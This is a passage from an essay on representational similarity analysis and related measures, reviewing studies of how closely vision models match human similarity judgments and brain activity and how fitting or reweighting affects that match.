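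RSA's entry in this table depends on the distance measure it uses. Correlation distance ignores the strength of each response, but rotating the points can change the distance.

The measures can diverge widely even in a simple case. In system A, one unit distinguishes animals from vehicles and another distinguishes the smaller member of each group from the larger. System B has the same two units, but its size unit responds strongly and its animal-vehicle unit responds weakly.

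| Image | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Wolf | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Car | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Van | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

We can convert A into B by dividing the first number by 3 and multiplying the second by 3. Linear prediction therefore gives a perfect score of 1 in both directions. But the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in A and the car in B, and RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation gives 0.5. CKA is 0.22, and the correlation after the best Procrustes rotation is 0.6. These scales are not comparable, so the lower CKA score doesn't mean that the systems are less alike by CKA than by RSA. But only linear prediction gives a perfect score, so the measures differ on whether A and B are equivalent.

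Prediction can also work in only one direction. If B lost its first unit, A could still predict everything in B, but B could no longer predict whether A was responding to an animal or a vehicle. Williams warns against confusing prediction measures with geometric ones. A high prediction score means that one system carries enough information to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means that they organise the information in the same way.

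It is hard to say in general how much a measure should ignore. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, early machine-learning measures ignored any difference that an invertible linear map could remove, until Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that this made trained and untrained networks look alike. Kornblith's group proposed linear CKA as a stricter replacement, but a 2023 paper showed that one can change CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

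Ignoring rotation has a better justification. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, explain that if the noise in a population of neurons is the same in every direction and its distribution is known, the distances between responses determine all the information the population carries about the stimuli. After a rotation, a later neuron that computes a weighted sum of the responses could still extract the same information by using different weights. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen say it is often tacitly assumed that some neuron does extract this information, but the argument shows only that one could.

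### Does anything make one measure the right one?

The philosopher Bojana Grujičić argues that researchers currently have no good basis for choosing a distance measure. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, she considers the claim that a network explains human object recognition because its similarity structure matches the brain's. She concentrates on correlation distance, which discards overall response strength, and Euclidean distance, which keeps it. Which one is right depends on whether response strength helps later areas tell animals from objects. The two distances therefore reflect different hypotheses about the vehicles of representation, and switching between them changes which mechanisms in the brain and the network a researcher is comparing.

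Her main example is a 2014 study by Ramírez and colleagues of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Participants saw faces at five angles, from −90° to 90°, above and below the point they were looking at. The study compared the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view with the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45° left and 45° right. The single-view hypothesis fitted the data better when the analysis used correlation distance, but the two were indistinguishable when it used Euclidean distance. The hypotheses come from rival theories of how people recognise faces, so the choice of distance affects whether the data favour one theory over the other.

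Grujičić says that researchers have no basis for choosing between the measures, because they rarely check whether the properties that a measure picks out matter for recognising objects. She suggests testing whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar errors, including on unusual images such as silhouettes, as they should if the measure is relevant. A better test would be to change the neural activity and see how this affects recognition.

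The natural reply to Grujičić is that the choice of measure should depend on the research question. Someone who wants to know whether a brain region contains enough information to reconstruct a network's responses should use prediction. Someone who wants to know whether images that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other should use RSA or CKA. Williams takes roughly this view, though not in response to Grujičić, and recommends reporting several measures because no single one captures everything.

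I think this answers part of the objection, because two measures can reasonably give different answers to different questions. But we can't tell which measure to use for whether a network recognises objects the way people do until we know which properties of the activity people use to recognise objects, and Grujičić says that evidence is missing.

Recent work on choosing measures mostly tests how well they serve some other goal, such as separating families of models. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision models to see which measures best separate families such as convolutional networks and transformers. They scored each measure by d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored highest at 3.95, followed by a method that matches individual units (3.59),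 Procrustes (3.03) and linear prediction (2.02). *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) and *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) both propose merging several measures into one. The second reports that the merged measure separated brain regions and model families more sharply than any single measure.

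Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes models from the same family should cluster together, even though models from different families may sometimes converge. This is a serious limitation for assessing shared content, because two models could carry the same contents in very different vehicles, and a measure that is good at detecting architecture might therefore score them as dissimilar.

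Other work addresses how to interpret a measure's scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that raw scores can be biased when there are few images and many units, and proposes a calibration that works for any measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a rise in one score does not mean two systems are converging in every aspect of their geometry.

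In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) measure whether two systems use similar strategies to classify images. For each pair of categories, such as cars and faces, they find the direction in each system's activation space that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction shows how strongly the system's activity favours one category over the other. They then correlate the images' positions in one system with their positions in the other. Because they compare only these positions, the measure excludes activity that doesn't help with the classification.

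The correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, tended to match the monkeys less well (r = −0.70). This method comes closer than RSA to measuring what a system could use its states for. But the monkeys only looked at the pictures and did not classify them, and Qian and colleagues assumed that each brain and network would read its own activity in the best possible linear way. The results therefore describe the decisions that the activity would support under that assumption. The monkeys may rely on quite different aspects of the activity when they have to tell a car from a face.

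## How closely do vision models match human similarity judgments?

Vision models agree with human similarity judgments far more than chance. In studies that also measured how well people agree with one another, the models usually fell short of that level.

These results come from models that researchers have not adjusted to match human judgments. Researchers measure the distances between images in one of the model's layers, or prompt the model for ratings, without changing how much each feature counts. Unadjusted scores are the cleanest evidence for the first premise of the argument from similarity to shared content, since a fitted model may match people only because researchers made it match.

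### Shape, category and training

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested three networks that had learned to label photographs. They used 54 photographs of objects from six categories, chosen so that each object had a close match in shape from another category. Participants judged how similar the objects were either in shape or in category. The networks' correlation with the shape judgments was between 0.3 and 0.4, close to the limit set by disagreement among the participants. The networks correlated much more weakly with the category judgments.

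Much simpler programs also did well on the shape judgments, because the shapes people perceived in these photographs were close to the physical outlines. The networks did better than the simple programs when perceived shape differed from the physical outline. For example, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes that one could group either by their overall proportions or by whether they were spiky, smooth or cube-like. People grouped them by the second property, and the top layers of the networks did much the same, while most of the simple programs followed the proportions. For letters from six invented fonts, the networks accounted for all the variation in human judgments that was not due to noise.

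Networks did less well when people were free to decide what similarity meant. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, had 16 people spend an hour arranging 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and man-made objects on a screen. No layer of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 reached the noise ceiling. Category labels supplied by other people, such as "face" and "animal", predicted the arrangements better than any network layer did, after both were fitted to the data. VGG-16 predicted the arrangements no better than AlexNet, even though it makes far fewer mistakes in labelling photographs.

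In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used three sets of human judgments to study why some networks agree with people more than others. A network's size and architecture made almost no difference to this agreement, while its training data and the objective it was trained to optimise mattered much more.

### The match depends on the images

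Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, tested networks on drawings, which people recognise easily even though they leave out most of what a photograph contains. They used 128 amateur sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs. The 85 participants each completed 200 trials, picking which of two sketches was more like a target sketch. Mukherjee and Rogers compared these choices with those of five networks, taking a network's choice to be the sketch whose activations were closer to the target's.

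All participants saw the same 20 triplets among their trials, and on these the average participant sided with the majority 73.1% of the time. No model could score higher than that, because even one that always made the majority's choice would disagree with everyone in the minority. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If all 85 participants had chosen at random, they would still have sided with the majority about 54% of the time, because random choices usually produce a small majority.

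All five networks scored above chance (50%), but none reached the ceiling. The highest score came from CLIP, which had learned from a huge collection of captioned images to give each image and its caption similar representations.

A second experiment used 64 abstract shapes that don't resemble familiar objects, with 40 new participants. The unadjusted networks predicted people's choices better than they had for the sketches, though they still fell short of the ceiling. But CLIP went from the best of the five networks to the worst. Mukherjee and Rogers suggest that its activations contain a lot of information irrelevant to how people judge these shapes. So the model that best matches people on one kind of image may not do so on another.

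The networks' success with sketches seems to come mostly from capturing which ones show the same kind of thing. Mukherjee and Rogers made a map of the sketches from people's choices and used regression to predict where each sketch would lie. A sketch's category alone (bird, dog, car or chair) accounted for 91% of the variation in distances on the map, while CLIP accounted for 84%. Adding a network to the category labels and other simple descriptions of the sketches raised the total by at most one percentage point. For the abstract shapes, adding a network to simple descriptions explained another 11 to 29 percentage points of the variation along each dimension of the map. These figures come from fitted models, so they don't measure the unadjusted match.

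Yet the labels that explained 91% of the variation on the map were only somewhat better than chance at predicting individual choices. A label helps only if exactly one of the two options belongs to the target's category, which happens in about 37% of random triplets. In the rest, someone who knew only the labels would have to guess. Even if people always picked the option from the target's category in that 37%, labels would predict only about 69% of all choices. As in the earlier example with animals and vehicles, separating the categories was enough for a high score on the map.

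This study also supports the conclusion that training matters more than architecture. Two of the five networks were transformers with the same design, one trained to label photographs and the other trained as CLIP. After fitting, the CLIP version did best of the five on both the sketches and the shapes, and the other transformer did worst. But CLIP's training set was also much larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

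### Asking a model for ratings

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text, so researchers can ask them how similar two images are. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked nine such models to rate the similarity of pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Newer systems have since overtaken all of them. The 360 photographs, 12 for each of 30 types of rock, gave 64,620 pairs. For comparison, the researchers also measured distances between the photographs' activations within CLIP-style image encoders and within ordinary image classifiers.

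When Sanders and colleagues averaged the similarities by type of rock, the vision-language models correlated best with human ratings, followed by the CLIP-style encoders and then the classifiers. For individual pairs of photographs, the correlations were modest for every model. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human data, since most pairs had only one or two ratings. That is plausible, but they don't report a noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is noise rather than real disagreement. Averaging also hides some disagreements. The similarity between two types of rock is an average over 144 pairs of photographs, so a model could get many of those pairs wrong and still get the average right.

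In Sanders and colleagues' study, larger models generally matched human judgments better, with some notable exceptions. This seems to conflict with what Muttenthaler's group found, but the study doesn't show that size alone improves the match. The larger models tended to be vision-language models, which were also trained and tested differently. The researchers gave a vision-language model both photographs at once, so it could compare them directly, whereas they gave a classifier each photograph separately and then compared the results.

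Sanders and colleagues also asked whether models and people arrange the rocks along the same dimensions, such as lightness and grain size. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's similarities into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated and stretched each map to fit one based on human ratings. Because of this mild fitting, the correlations below are not raw scores.

The last column of the table shows how well each map predicted people's behaviour in an earlier experiment, where participants had learned a different task, sorting 120 rocks into ten types. The predictions assumed that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember, and that similarity falls off exponentially with distance *d* on the map, as e^(−*cd*). The more similar a rock is to the remembered examples of a type, the more likely people should be to assign it to that type.

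| Source of the map | Average correlation with the human map | Correlation for red–green hue | Variation in people's sorting explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | – | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP-style encoder | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

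All the models matched people well on lightness, grain size and shininess, but the classifier and the CLIP-style encoder hardly captured the difference between red and green. GPT-4o's low score for hue came partly from reducing its ratings to eight dimensions. With ten, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.80.

The maps from GPT-4o and Llama predicted people's sorting better than the map from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that these models provide a less noisy version of human similarity. This could well be right, since there were so few human ratings per pair. But GPT-4o might recognise some types of rock and rate two rocks of the same type as more alike, which would help predict how people sort rocks by type even if it did not reflect how similar the rocks look to people. The advantage also nearly disappeared (92.7% against 92.1%) when the researchers added five more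 dimensions and let the importance of each dimension vary.

Qwen's map matched the human map best on average, but it was much worse than GPT-4o's and Llama's at predicting how people sorted items. A close match to the human map therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's similarities will predict what people do.

### Shepard's law of generalization

The exponential curve in the rock study comes from a law that Shepard proposed in 1987. To generalize is to respond to a new thing as one has learned to respond to another. For example, a bird that a bumblebee has stung may avoid other insects that look like bumblebees. Shepard's universal law of generalization holds that the probability of generalizing from one stimulus to another falls as the distance between them in psychological space grows, steeply at first and then more gradually. The curve is supposed to have the same general form for all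 kinds of stimuli. Studies usually find one of these two forms, where *d* is the distance and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants:

Exponential: g(d) = a·e^(−bd) + c

Gaussian: g(d) = a·e^(−bd²) + c

Shepard's law describes a curve along which similarity falls as the distance between items grows. Researchers normally derive these distances from people's own judgments through multidimensional scaling. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) tests whether human similarity ratings follow the same kind of curve when the distances come from the last hidden layers of 24 vision models. The six sets of 120 photographs, including animals, furniture and vegetables, came from Joshua Peterson and colleagues, who had collected ten human ratings for each pair.

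Curves fit the ratings better than a straight line did. On average, a line accounted for 68% of the variation, an exponential for 82% and a Gaussian for 85%. Curves fit better for every family of models, whether trained on labels, captions or neither, so this result doesn't seem to depend on a particular architecture, objective or dataset. When Carstensen and colleagues compared the photographs pixel by pixel, no curve reliably fit better than the line across all six sets.

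The Gaussian's success is only loosely consistent with Shepard's law, in which similarity falls most steeply at the shortest distances. A Gaussian is almost flat there and becomes steep only further out. Carstensen and colleagues accept it as a form of the law because earlier studies of people and animals sometimes found Gaussian curves too.

They also report that the models' distances explained about 87% of the variation in the distances derived from human judgments, compared with 8% for pixels. But they calculated this after sorting the pairs into 100 bins by distance and averaging within each bin, which removes most of the disagreement about individual pairs. Each set has 7,140 pairs, so equally full bins would hold about 71 each. With bins of that size, a model whose distances explained only 25% of the variation among single pairs would explain about 96% of the variation among the bins.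 The 87% figure is therefore compatible with a much weaker match for single pairs. The binned curves also show how similarity falls off on average, so they could look much the same for a model that got many pairs wrong.

Carstensen and colleagues found that, across all six sets of images, all the models did worst on the pairs that people found most alike. For instance, a model might represent two photographs of giraffes as less similar than people rate them. Part of the effect may be statistical, since any imperfect predictor tends to underestimate the highest values. But if the rest is real, the models are better at reproducing the broad differences people see than the fine ones.

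### Whose similarity structure?

Chong, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared by far the most models, but they measured the models' match to people only indirectly, through predicted brain activity. They presented the work, *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images*, at the Vision Sciences Society's meeting in May 2026. Three to six people rated the similarity of each of the 4,950 pairs formed from 100 photographs. The researchers then correlated predicted activity in 19 visual regions of the brain with these ratings, with 573 vision models, and with 64 language models, which presumably worked from descriptions of the photographs.

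Late visual regions matched people's ratings better than early ones (average correlations of 0.36 and 0.28). Language models also matched late regions better than early ones (0.27 and 0.19), whereas vision models matched both about equally, at 0.18. The researchers conclude that people judge similarity largely by meaning, and that language models reproduce this better than vision models do.

But these correlations don't show how closely any of the models match people. With correlations of 0.36 and 0.18 to the same brain region, the direct correlation between people's ratings and a model could be anywhere from −0.85 to 0.98, because the two might match different aspects of the region's activity.

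Averaged human ratings may also not describe any individual. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed eight people separately in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*. Each person had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs inside a circle. Their arrangements correlated with their own fMRI-measured brain activity at an average of only 0.146. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.198, for models that predicted each person's brain activity from the images, and 0.245 for DreamSim, a vision model trained on other people's similarity judgments.

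Some of this shortfall is surely noise, since 45 minutes isn't long for estimating 4,950 distances. But some of the differences between people seem to be real. When the researchers adjusted DreamSim to each person's arrangement, it predicted that person's judgments of other photographs better in all eight cases. The adjusted models also largely reproduced which people had made similar judgments.

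These differences didn't correspond to differences in brain activity. Among the 28 pairs of participants, those who arranged the photographs more alike did not have more similar brain responses (correlation −0.19, not significant). With only eight participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

People may agree more when there is an obvious way to sort the images. In the study by Jozwik and colleagues, 15 of the 16 participants said they had grouped the pictures by category. Each participant was also consistent over the hour, with each new arrangement correlating at 0.98, on average, with their earlier ones. The pictures showed single objects on a plain background, whereas photographs of whole scenes, such as those in the October study, can be sorted in many more ways.

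If people differ, a model can match their average perfectly without matching any of them. Suppose one person judges similarity only by kind of object and another only by colour. Here are their dissimilarities for a red apple, a green apple and a red car:

| Pair | Person who sorts by kind | Person who sorts by colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple and green apple | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red apple and red car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
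| Green apple and red car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that gave kind and colour equal weight would correlate at 1 with the average of the two people's judgments but only at 0.5 with each person's. The two people's judgments correlate with each other at −0.5. By the usual standards the model would look excellent, because it correlates better with each person than they do with each other, even though neither person weights kind and colour equally.

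### Does the model's similarity structure match the human one?

The scores support the claim that many models, without any adjustment, rank pairs of images by similarity partly as people do. This is weaker than the first premise of the argument. The agreement doesn't come from comparing pixels alone, and it holds for models with quite different training.

How closely vision models match human similarity judgments depends on the images and on what people are judging. Unadjusted networks came close to the human limit for the shapes of photographed objects and reached it for the invented fonts. They fell short of it for the sketches, the abstract shapes and the 92 pictures of objects. The best studies of recent vision models don't settle how close those models come to the limit, because the studies either lack a noise ceiling or average over many pairs.

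Humans also have no single similarity structure for a model to match. The same photographs produce one structure when people judge shape and another when they judge category, and individuals differ even when given the same instructions. The premise that models match human similarity judgments can therefore be true only for specific images, a specific layer or method of measuring similarity in the model, and a specific group of people making one kind of judgment. With those specified, it is nearly true of the networks that Kubilius and colleagues compared with human judgments of shape. When people choose their own basis for judging similarity, the evidence so far supports only a partial match, and for sketches much of that match may come from sorting them into a few broad categories.

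## Is the match still evidence after a model has been fitted to human judgments?

If a fitted model matches human similarity judgments on new images, that is good evidence that the model contains information relevant to those judgments. It is much weaker evidence that the model arranged the images as people do before fitting, because the fitting may have produced that arrangement. Researchers fit models because unadjusted ones usually match people only partly. A common method is reweighting, which changes how much each of a model's features counts towards similarity.

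### How weights change the order of similarities

One way to measure how similar two images are to a network is to multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. Reweighting gives each product its own weight:

s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · fᵢₖ · fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for image i, and wₖ is the weight on that unit. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the unadjusted similarity.

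Suppose that one unit responds to spots and another to animals:

| Image | Spots | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 3 | 2 |
| Sofa in leopard print | 3 | 0 |
| Lion | 0 | 2 |

Before any adjustment, the leopard's similarity to the sofa is 9 and its similarity to the lion is 4. Applying a weight of 0.2 to spots and 2 to animals changes these figures to 1.8 and 8, so the lion becomes the more similar of the two even though the network's activations haven't changed.

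Reweighting can't supply information that the features lack. If the network had only the unit for spots, no positive weight would make the leopard more similar to the lion than to the sofa.

### Fitting a network to ratings of photographs

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, applied this formula to the six sets of 120 photographs that Carstensen and colleagues later reused. Five sets each covered one domain (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture or vegetables), and the sixth was a mixture. More than 1,200 people rated pairs from 0 to 10. Of the networks Peterson and colleagues tested, the image classifier VGG predicted the ratings best. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that VGG explained.

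| Photographs | Unadjusted | Reweighted, tested on new photographs | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

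VGG's last hidden layer has 4,096 units, and each set has only 7,140 pairs, so the weights could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data. Peterson and colleagues guarded against this by penalising large weights and cross-validating, fitting the weights to part of the data and testing them on the rest. When they shuffled the network's features, the same procedure explained no more than 1% of the variation, so an arbitrary list of 4,096 numbers would not have done as well as VGG.

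The two reweighted columns differ in what the researchers held back for testing. For the higher scores, they held back pairs, but each photograph in a test pair also appeared in about 100 of the pairs used for fitting, so the weights could reflect peculiarities of that photograph. For the lower scores, no photograph was used in both fitting and testing. On average, reweighting raised the score from 0.37 to 0.68 in the easier test but only to 0.49 in the harder one, a loss of about three-fifths of the improvement. Some of this loss may be due to having less data for fitting, since the harder test excludes pairs that mix a training photograph with a test photograph.

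To see what the unadjusted features missed, Peterson and colleagues also made maps and tree diagrams of the animals from people's ratings and from VGG's activations. The human ratings produced distinct clusters and a sensible taxonomy, but VGG's activations produced neither. Reweighting the activations restored most of both. The activations must have contained much of the information needed to group the animals, even though the unadjusted distances between them did not reflect it.

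Peterson and colleagues also tested the weights on a task that didn't involve ratings. They took 120 new photographs from each domain and had a computer divide them into two, three or four groups, using either the unadjusted or the reweighted similarities. New participants then learned the groups by trial and error. They did better with the groups based on the reweighted similarities, which suggests that the weights had captured something about how people see these kinds of objects. However, reweighting simpler, hand-designed image features made the groups harder to learn.

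### Do the weights work for new categories?

In every test, weights that Peterson and colleagues learned from a single set did worse on another set than no reweighting. Weights learned from the fruits, for instance, explained 14% of the variation in human judgments of the animals, compared with 58% without reweighting.

Fitting a single set of weights to all six sets worked much better, raising the variation explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights learned from any five sets predicted the sixth about as well, with scores from 0.53 to 0.63. These figures are hard to accept as they stand. The score for fruits (0.63) is higher than both the score for weights fitted to fruits (0.53) and the reliability of the ratings (0.57), while animals, the easiest set in the table above, have the lowest score. We would expect this pattern if the figures described the fit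 to the five training sets rather than the prediction of the sixth.

A later method provides better evidence about new categories. It starts from 49 interpretable dimensions, such as how animal-like an object is, which researchers had derived from 1.46 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects. A linear regression first predicts an image's score on each dimension from a network's activations. The method then uses these scores to calculate how often people would leave two images together, averaged over every possible third image.

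On 48 objects from categories outside the original 1,854, one CLIP network's predictions correlated at 0.85 with people's similarity judgments. Similarities calculated from people's own ratings of the objects on the 49 dimensions correlated with those judgments at 0.84. A set of weights that works this well for unfamiliar categories must rely on information about objects in general in the network's features, not just on a record of the training images.

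The method did much worse on Peterson and colleagues' single-domain sets, where its correlations with human ratings never exceeded about 0.54. In the odd-one-out task behind the 49 dimensions, people had mostly compared objects of different kinds, so their choices contained little information about what makes two chairs alike. A method that works on new categories may therefore still do poorly on finer comparisons.

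### Available information and existing organisation

If a fit also works on new images, it shows that the information is linearly available in the layer, meaning that a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to recover it. It does not show that the layer's own distances follow human similarities, or that the network ever uses the information. In the example, information about which images show animals was available before the fitting, but the unadjusted network still put the leopard closer to the sofa.

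Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, describe this possibility as having "the right features in the wrong proportions". They imagine two networks that both detect edges at every angle. One has the same number of detectors for each angle, while most of the other's units detect a single angle. The networks have the same kinds of features but will still differ in which images they represent as similar.

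Storrs and colleagues tested how much such proportions matter by comparing nine image classifiers, of 8 to 201 layers, with fMRI recordings from 24 people viewing 62 images. They focused on the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They reduced each layer to 100 dimensions, weighted those dimensions, and then weighted the layers. They tested the weights on images and people not used in the fitting.

Networks with random connections and no reweighting within layers explained about 12% of the variation that was not due to noise. Fitting these networks by reweighting their features raised this to roughly 20%, about as much as training them to label photographs did, and doing both raised it to 48%. Training seems to give networks useful features, but not in the proportions found in the brain.

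Fitting also hid differences between the networks. Before reweighting within layers, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the normal variation among people, but afterwards none did. Storrs and colleagues recommend using unfitted scores to judge which kind of training produces an organisation like the brain's.

The same nine networks could also be fitted to the primary visual cortex, which processes images at an early stage. The two regions arrange the images quite differently. One person's dissimilarities in either region correlated at about 0.38 with the group average for that region, but at only 0.16 with the average for the other. After fitting, the networks predicted both regions well, mainly because the fit for the primary visual cortex gave more weight to earlier layers.

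Before fitting, the layers that best matched the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex were about equally deep, at 59% and 56% of the way through the network. After fitting, they were at 48% and 70%. In these data, the correspondence between earlier layers and earlier vision appeared only after the researchers had adjusted the weights. These results count against the view that the networks already had both arrangements in different layers.

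Fitting a model to human judgments can make a match likely whether or not the model and humans share content. That would raise P(M | not S) and weaken the match as evidence of shared content. The size of this effect depends on how freely the researchers could adjust the model and how much the test differed from the data they fitted.

### Training a network to arrange images as people do

Reweighting changes how researchers interpret a network's representations but leaves the network itself unchanged. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in Nature in November 2025, describes a way to change the network. The paper's lead author, Lukas Muttenthaler, explains in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* that the researchers asked what models lack in "how they organize and form representations" as well as in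 performance.

Muttenthaler's group began with a "teacher" model, a version of SigLIP trained on images paired with text. They fitted a transformation of its features, x′ = Wx + b, to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. Peterson and colleagues had given each feature one weight, but W can also mix features together. With 1,152 features, W contains about 1.3 million numbers. A penalty kept the transformation from disturbing each image's nearest neighbours too much. The teacher's agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

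The group then used the teacher to generate far more judgments than they could have collected from people. They sorted the photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters according to the teacher's similarities, and assembled ten million triplets by drawing two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability that each pair was the most similar:

p(i, j) = e^s(i, j) / (e^s(i, j) + e^s(i, k) + e^s(j, k))

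Similarities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities therefore show how close the decision was as well as which image to reject. Finally, the researchers adjusted the connections of "student" networks to bring their probabilities closer to the teacher's, with a penalty for moving the connections far from their original settings.

To test the students, the group collected new human choices for triplets at three levels. The table shows how often the models picked the same image as the majority of participants. Guessing would score 33%.

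| Images in the triplet | Before training on the teacher's judgments | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models can score above the human figure because a typical participant departs from the majority fairly often. The largest gains were on comparisons between very different things. One of the original classifiers, for instance, represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it represented them as closer to other animals.

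The students also improved on measures they had not been trained to match. People take longer over difficult triplets, and the students' uncertainty now tracked these response times. For triplets from three categories, the correlation was about 0.5, up from between −0.01 and 0.18. The students also classified images better from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 tests, and did better on photographs chosen to mislead networks. Matching the teacher's choices did not guarantee any of these improvements, so they are better evidence of a general change than the odd-one-out scores alone.

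The retrained students organise images more as people do, without further reweighting, because the researchers trained them to. This is not evidence that the original networks had this organisation, and their scores before retraining suggest that they mostly lacked it for broad comparisons. It also does not show that all the information was already in the students, as successful reweighting would. Some of it may have come from the teacher, which had learned from a huge collection of captioned images.

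### Don't people reweight features too?

Peterson and colleagues defend reweighting by appealing to what psychologists call dimensional attention. When people compare fruits, they can ignore whatever distinguishes fruits from vehicles and concentrate on differences among fruits. A network trained to tell a thousand kinds of object apart was not trained to adjust to a set of fruits, so reweighting may only be making the adjustment that people make for themselves. On this view, the unadjusted scores exaggerate the difference between networks and people.

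Storrs and colleagues give another reason for reweighting a model, which applies to brain data. A scanner may pick up some features of neural activity more strongly than others, so even a perfect model of the brain could need reweighting to match the recordings.

Attention plausibly explains some of the gap on single-domain sets, but it can't explain the whole gap. If the networks' only problem were failing to adjust to a narrow context, they should do well when the images are varied. But VGG explained only 37% of the variation in ratings of the mixed photographs, and the reliability of those ratings was 0.70. In the Nature study, the lowest-scoring classifier did barely better than guessing on triplets from three different categories.

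People and the networks in these studies also get their weights from different sources. The networks got theirs from thousands of people's answers, but a person can switch from comparing animals to comparing fruits without seeing other people's answers first. Even Muttenthaler's retrained student networks don't adjust to context.

A fairer test of the defence would use weights obtained without similarity judgments. Researchers could train a network's weights on a task that people also perform, such as telling varieties of fruit apart, and then compare the similarities between its representations of fruit with human similarity ratings. If the match improved, this would suggest the network and people adjust to the task in similar ways.

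## Can humans and models agree on similarity while relying on different features?

Two systems can agree closely on which images are similar while responding to different properties. RSA compares distances between responses, and a distance doesn't show which properties of the images produced it. Suppose one system responds only to shininess and another only to shape. A balloon and a light bulb are shiny and round, while a dog is neither, so both systems will put the balloon and the bulb close together and the dog far from them.

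In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call shininess and shape "second-order confounds" in a set like this. An ordinary confound only has to vary with another feature, as grass does with cows in photographs. For a second-order confound, the distances between objects must also match, so objects that differ a lot in shininess must also differ a lot in shape. The researchers built such confounds into four studies, using networks and simple functions whose features they knew.

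### Comparing points by distance or by angle

The simplest study used points on a plane instead of images. One system measured the similarity of two points by the distance *d* between them, and the other by the angle θ between the lines that join them to the origin:

Similarity by distance: e^(−d²/2σ²)

Similarity by angle: cos θ

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Dujmović and colleagues drew 100 points, half around (1, 8) and half around (8, 1). The cluster centres are 9.9 units apart, and the lines from the origin to them form an angle of about 76°. Both systems therefore gave high similarity to pairs of points within a cluster and low similarity to pairs across clusters, and their similarity tables correlated highly.

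The researchers then drew points around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero. Distance still separated the clusters but angle did not, and the correlation was low.

Neither system had changed between the two tests. Someone who had seen only the first set of points would have concluded that the systems work alike. Dujmović and colleagues call this misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the score's dependence on the test stimuli a "modulation effect".

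### One pixel as a clue

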